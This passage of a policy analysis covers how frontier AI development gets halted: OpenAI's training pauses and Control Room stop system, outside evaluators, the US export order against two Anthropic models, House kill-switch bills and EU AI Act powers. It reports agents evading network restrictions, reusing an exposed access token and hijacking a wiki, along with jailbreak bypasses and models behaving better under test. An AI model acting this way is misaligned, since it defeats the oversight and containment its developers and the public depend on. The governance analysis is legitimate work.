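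These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, decided what result was good enough and approved the restart. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The large run had already restarted by the time outsiders could read the case for restarting it.

### The September pause and the halt system

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in a training exercise had to find obscure information without the internet. When its searches failed, it looked for ways around the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, which it asked for help 18 times. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts applied, staff missed the limit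 by two hours.

OpenAI then extended the stop to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites, and within hours it announced the wider pause. It would resume work once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it. This condition was clearer than the framework's, although OpenAI itself decided when it had been met. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (in Russian) reports that training restarted with the models cut off from the internet.

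The September exercise had a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. A written safety case makes such errors easier to locate afterwards, but does not prevent them. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It described matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

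In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number, and every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. A stop order cancels that permission, and the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests.

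Perez found that this kind of technical means was often missing where an agentic system could have been stopped but was not. But the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. In September, the time between the alert and the end of the run was more than 250 times as long. Monitoring software can now send the order without waiting for a person, which would remove most of that delay if the software works. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or figures on how often it has stopped a job.

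### Thresholds at other companies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks. A 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before suitable protections are ready as one of the elements that developers' policies share. It warns that each policy takes a distinct approach, so the same test result may lead to different measures at different companies. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for its view of how dangerous its models are, and has had METR review several of them. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any safety incident. In September, according to Perez, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario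 Amodei, that included coordinated capability checkpoints.

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, and OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Around the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies adopt shared thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross one. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some gains, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

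### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can at least check whether a company's account of a test is fair. METR had done so before it had an office in any of the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

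In October, six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, on roughly the same terms as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the evidence about its models could help attackers or competitors, so the company cannot publish it all. Evaluators can examine the evidence in confidence and tell the public what they conclude.

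OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is assessing both alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

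The table compares Anthropic's three tiers of access, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with the terms for Apollo that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | Anything, by refusing approval |
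| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Findings, without approval | Redacted passages, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices, without approval | Narrowly defined passages, which METR may dispute in public |
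| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and certain staff | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limits | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

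In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thinks OpenAI has delivered much less. Only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a concern about the company may well say nothing. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff.

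None of the published terms requires either company to act on an evaluator's findings. Both companies have promised the White House that they will use external auditors or evaluators, but that promise is also voluntary.

### Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation. Transformer (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, methods that reliably get round the model's safeguards. During one of the institute's cyber exercises, which had open internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, one of which involved reusing an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. The institute identified its own set-up as a possible cause, because nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. OpenAI published an account of the incident that includes this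 criticism.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. These requirements could give the institute a right to test models that it now sees only because developers agree, but they would not automatically give it the power to halt a release.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took over the voluntary testing agreements that the government's former AI Safety Institute had signed. Perez points out that the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI expressly states that it does not authorise compulsory approval before release. Even so, a government request can be hard to refuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest after the administration asked it to. A company that complies with an informal request has no written trigger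 to dispute and no formal review to use.

Much less has been published about what either institute may disclose over a company's objection than about METR's rights at Anthropic, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether an institute's silence means it found nothing serious.

### Whether evaluators should have powers

The case for keeping evaluators without powers rests on access, candour and speed. Four competing companies let METR examine their most capable models in early 2026, although no law required it. If an evaluator could order a halt, company lawyers would have a strong reason to control what employees told it. Voluntary arrangements are also quick to set up. METR was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, whereas the law that Australia promised in response to the Medicare breach is not due until 2027.

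Evaluators can sometimes change a company's conduct by publishing. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that its models could automate AI research, then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions with a list of the differences, and promised another review if the final text altered its opinion. But this process worked because Anthropic chose to cooperate. The older post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says the organisation never meant to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight.

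The counterargument is that the company still judges its own compliance. OpenAI wrote the threshold for Astra, interpreted it, tested the safeguards and approved the restart. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their own evaluators, and Reuters found that in negotiations both had sought considerable control over what those evaluators could publish. The gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's agreements shows that an evaluator with no legal rights cannot insist on better terms.

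OpenAI also controls much of what evaluators can hear from its staff, because it approves in advance which employees may speak freely to Apollo. Mowshowitz reports that former safety researchers at the company find these terms unacceptable. A company may legitimately protect its secrets, but when it alone decides what staff may properly discuss with evaluators, employees cannot easily tell a security breach from a frank remark the company dislikes. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, with an outside body to hear disputes, would make that distinction clearer without giving evaluators any power over models.

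Perez proposes giving independent evaluators and supervising authorities a legal right to the evidence needed to justify a stop, and giving authorities a separate emergency power to order one. Because evaluators could not order a stop themselves, much of the case for evaluators without powers would still hold. Employees would still have a reason to be less candid, since they would know that their answers could lead to an order. But a company could not end an investigation by withdrawing access.

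## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

No outside evaluator can order an AI company to withdraw a model, but in June 2026 the US government used an export law to force a withdrawal. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The worldwide shutdown came about a day after the first warning, and officials acted without a published standard, a formal review or a written condition for ending the restriction.

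### From release to shutdown

Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, were the same model with different safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block help with cyberattacks. The safety of Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on how well these classifiers worked.

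Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of this protection. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said the government had not objected.

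Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side describes a call at 1 p.m. in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they did not explain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied any refusal to fix the bypass. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, Amodei asked for more time and information and would not commit to taking the model down. This version is compatible with much of both accounts. If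 it is right, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the model should stay available while Anthropic investigated, which a rule agreed beforehand could have settled.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026) reports that the company now needed a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign national access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

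### Whether the bypass was dangerous

The warning that led the White House to act came from Amazon, a private company with a large financial stake in Anthropic, although American and British government testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Acting on an outsider's report is fine if someone competent checks it first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing centre, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has disclosed no specific national security finding, as Perez points out.

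On the night of the order, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws the model had identified were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that narrower bypasses exist for every model on the market, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the single exploit that had been demonstrated, and all eight could produce it, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. In Moussouris's view, the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders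 ask every day.

The government considered the bypass much more serious than Anthropic did. Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon operable, and officials on the calls cited a review of Amazon's findings by the National Security Agency (NSA). One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This argument has some force against Anthropic's comparisons, which show that Amazon's researchers got nothing special out of Fable 5 but do not rule out that a more determined attacker could have got more. Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous to release without classifiers. Still, the public evidence on the bypass itself favours Anthropic, though the NSA's review, which is not public, might change that assessment.

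### Export law as a power to stop

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Lutnick's order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

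The letter contained no trigger that a developer could have known in advance and tried to avoid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a set list of countries, including Russia and China, which does not obviously explain why the order also excluded every Canadian and Japanese user. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither sets a test for how serious a bypass must be. An official gave a rough standard only afterwards, telling Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

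The lack of a standard also made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the export order was further proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials may have acted purely on the technical risk, but this would have been much easier to believe if they had applied a published threshold to every developer.

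It is also uncertain whether using a model counts as an export. Under a rule on "deemed exports", a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends requests and receives answers, and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and declared in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that a foreign competitor can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this argument weak, because the rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program from deemed exports even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct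 the original code from it.

Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might be controlled if they helped someone build tools for cyberattack. That could justify restricting particular answers. To justify excluding all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, because the law had not traditionally covered it.

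R Street, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers to check. Fable 5 had a different kind of chokepoint. Every user reached it through services that Anthropic could switch off, so the order took effect within hours. The order would have achieved very little against a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

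Lutnick signed the letter, so there was a named decision-maker. Several other officials had taken part in the calls with Amodei, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and the National Cyber Director. Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Ordinary export licence applications, by contrast, also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

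The order also did not set a date on which the government would have to reconsider it. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Members of Congress also asked questions, but only afterwards. At the July hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

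### How the measure fitted the risk

Any danger came from how a user worded a request, regardless of nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American criminal would have kept full access while a hospital's security team in London lost it. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could also shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were those of Fable 5. As a result, the partners using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own systems lost access along with everyone else.

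Suspending Fable 5 alone, for all users, would have fitted the stated risk better. Export law probably would not have allowed that, because it restricts transfers abroad and to foreigners. Commerce got a complete shutdown only because, as Fortune (2026) reports, Anthropic could not effectively verify its users' nationality. A developer that checked passports could have kept both the model and the bypass available to Americans.

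The best defence of the order is that it was fast. If officials believed that anyone could turn a public model into a weapon, a blunt measure on Friday was better than a precise one a month later. But ninety minutes gave Anthropic little chance to reproduce Amazon's result, particularly as Anthropic's staff say that officials gave them no details. A company can reasonably pause a test on its own computers in that time because a false alarm would do little harm, but a false alarm about a public model does far more.

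### How access returned

Sacks gave the clearest statement of what would end the restriction when he wrote on social media on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reports. Fable 5 took longer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies were satisfied by 27 June, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. Departments that had not formally had to approve the restriction therefore had to approve its end. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working out with officials which further partners, in the United States and abroad, could use Mythos 5.

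Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is good evidence for reopening the model, but if the old safeguards were already so strong, it is also evidence that the shutdown was unnecessary.

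Each step of this staged return depended on evidence, but the process was improvised because nobody had published the standard that the repair had to meet. Anthropic also promised the government several things unrelated to the bypass, including earlier access to future models, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended existing work, and officials may not have demanded any of them. If the condition for ending the order had been written down, outsiders could have told which promises the repair required.

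Anthropic has also proposed a standard that might have served as a trigger, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion. With such a scale, officials and developers could argue about the same things, which they did not do in June. They could still have disagreed about the score, because it depends on what more skilled users might achieve with the bypass. An industry scale would also bind the government only if a law or regulation adopted it.

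### Voluntary testing with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory licensing. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify. The order also required agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners receive it. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

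The order defines a signal and a threshold for capability monitoring but does not tie either to any action. The section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this limits only what officials may claim to do under that section. Elsewhere the order preserves all the powers agencies already have by law, and Commerce used one of them to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The letter was consistent with the order's text, though not with what most developers would have taken the order to mean.

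OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 on a different basis, which Perez traces to the voluntary testing agreements. It staggered the release in late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and released the model more widely in July. OpenAI was free to refuse, but its executives had just seen a US order take two Anthropic models offline after Anthropic would not commit to a withdrawal.

At the July hearing, Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A person familiar with the matter had already described the arrangement to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". The threat probably makes developers more willing to submit models for testing, but they get none of the deadlines and appeals that a formal licensing law would normally contain.

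The administration then sought promises from the whole industry. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that reporting and fixing AI incidents is a national security duty. The declaration cannot itself create penalties, which require a statute or a regulation based on one.

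Firmer dates came on 3 December. Six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026), and minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before there is a common standard to audit against. A company that misses a date may be embarrassed, but breaking its promise is not in itself an offence.

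### Two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House in the summer of 2026 would replace parts of this arrangement with law. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, on 25 June. It is mostly about information. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July, with Moran as co-sponsor. It is mostly about the power to act on that information.

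| Part of the connection | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The developer's report, within 7 days of learning of the event and sooner if it poses an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm | The company's report, within 15 days of learning of the incident |
| Trigger for action | None | A finding that a covered incident has occurred |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
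| Deadline for the government | Inform congressional leaders within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or continuing, otherwise within 30 days | None for issuing an order |
| Measure | Orders and penalties to enforce the reporting duty | Any proportionate action, from suspending certain accounts to a full shutdown |
| Review | A hearing before any penalty | A petition within 48 hours, with an answer due in 5 days; a federal appeals court within 60 days |
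| End condition | None | None |
| Highest penalty | $2 million a day | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

Moran's list of reportable events includes attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, the theft of model weights, and the discovery that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or the automation of AI research. It also includes near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. An event doesn't count as a near miss if the developer's own safeguard prevented the harm, though it may still be reportable on another ground. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers.

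For OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the seven-day limit would have made a report on the alert of 27 June due on 4 July, three days before OpenAI restarted the tests and a week before its agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. That is soon enough to matter, but the bill might not have required a report. It exempts behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, unless the model is in commercial use or the behaviour suggests that it would act similarly in such use. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were only doing what the hacking test was designed to provoke, although nobody had designed it to make them take over an internal server. The bill would also have covered the research prototype only if the Secretary's designations extended to models that the government had never seen.

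Even if Commerce had received a report, it could not have used the bill to keep the tests off. The bill lets Commerce require corrective action to enforce the reporting duty, but that power does not cover the model itself. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, praises this restraint in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by Rep. Moran's office, because the government would learn about dangerous models "without dictating how companies innovate".

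The bill also tries to protect developers that report candidly. Governments could not use a report to regulate the developer or bring a case against it, except to enforce the reporting law itself. But agencies could use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce could presumably respond to a report with another "is informed" letter, so a developer that remembered the June order might still hesitate to report frankly. The protection would be more credible if the bill let agencies act on a report only when a stated trigger was met.

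Lieu's bill would supply much of what was missing in June. Covered companies would have to build and maintain the means to stop a model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. After an emergency order, the company would preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this. A petition for reconsideration would not suspend the order. If the department did not answer within five days, the petition would count as denied and the company could go to court.

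The bill's powers are much broader than the set of incidents that can trigger them. A covered incident is one in which an AI system sabotages an instruction to shut it down, conceals its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursues a goal that nobody intended, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A human user bypassing safeguards does not count unless it leads to one of these, so the government could not have used the bill against Fable 5. An emergency order also requires a finding that an incident has already occurred. The department could consider evidence of a credible risk only when deciding which technical controls companies must have.

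The bill might also not cover the Hugging Face breach, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The bill counts incidents only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could reply that some of the agents ran on a commercial model, and that a test is no longer controlled once the agents being tested have escaped onto the internet. A court might accept this argument, but a company facing a shutdown order would contest it.

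The bill's financial threshold leaves another gap. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes any model in the year of its release, when its dangers are least understood. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions by rule, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that. The bill does not similarly require the department to decide what a company must show before a model may return. Unless the department wrote such a condition into each order, a company in Anthropic's position would again have to negotiate the model's return.

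Neither bill has left committee. LegiScan lists no step for Moran's since its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Lieu's was still with the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants a vote before then. The Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

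A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also require incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, and Lieu would reject any bill that prevents states from going beyond the federal standard.

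## The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Commission can demand information about such a model, test it, and have it restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. It acts through its AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the rules on these models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach of Hugging Face.

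### What developers must report

The heaviest duties apply to developers of models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. A model normally belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so near misses do not count.

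The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report may leave gaps as long as the company records them. A report includes near misses only if they are part of a pattern that seems connected to the serious incident.

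Signatories of the Code also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. The company makes that judgement itself, as OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework, but in the EU a public authority can demand the evidence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that have not signed the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

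OpenAI reported that its agents had taken over a German wiki, where they made roughly 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that none of these deadlines obviously applies, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The Commission confirmed that it had received the report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was undue delay.

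Outside researchers had found the wiki activity, so the AI Office needs sources other than the developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two new channels for information about models. One is an anonymous inbox for people with inside knowledge, and the other takes complaints from companies that have built products on someone else's model. Members of the public can also use a complaints tool, but it covers AI systems, not the duties of model developers.

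### The scientific panel and the Commission's powers

Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 (European Commission, 2025) sets out the detailed rules. Members serve two-year terms and may not work for an AI developer, and at least four-fifths must be citizens of EU countries or of a few associated countries.

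The panel can also issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Article 90 requires only that the panel have "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. A simple majority of the members must approve the alert, or 31 votes in a full panel. The AI Office must then decide whether to use its powers, but it can choose not to.

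If the Office acts, it will usually start with Article 91, which lets the Commission require a developer to supply its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if that information is insufficient, or investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. For such a test, the European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

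METR's access at Anthropic is narrower and depends on the company's consent. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider any contract those experts have had with a developer over at least the previous year. This could make it harder to appoint evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which have the most experience of testing these models.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request measures to reduce a risk only if a test under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article therefore requires less evidence for a request to remove a model than for a request to add a safeguard. A court would probably expect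 the reverse, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

The Commission can enforce these requests with fines under Article 101. A developer that refuses a measure, denies access or supplies false information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights that EU law grants to sellers of ordinary products. The Commission must give its reasons for a measure and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to comment before adopting it.

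### An invented alert

Suppose a panel member who works at a university finds that a popular model, sold throughout the EU, can break into the software that controls water treatment plants. The member drafts an alert, and 34 of the 60 experts vote for it. The table shows what happens from the day the alert reaches the AI Office.

| Day | What happens in the example | Deadline in the law |
|---|---|---|
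| Before 0 | The panel debates the draft and votes | None |
| 0 to 30 | The AI Office asks for the test records on day 10, receives them on day 17 and decides on day 30 to act | Two weeks from receipt of the complete alert, here day 31 |
| 30 to 58 | The AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission gives the developer four weeks to supply information | The Commission sets one in each request |
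| 58 to 150 | The AI Office consults the Board, obtains access to the model and tests it with two outside experts | The Commission sets one for granting access; none for finishing the tests |
| 150 to 164 | The developer comments on the planned measure | At least ten working days, unless the matter is too urgent |
| 165 | The Commission requests the model's withdrawal | None, either for making the request or for complying with it |
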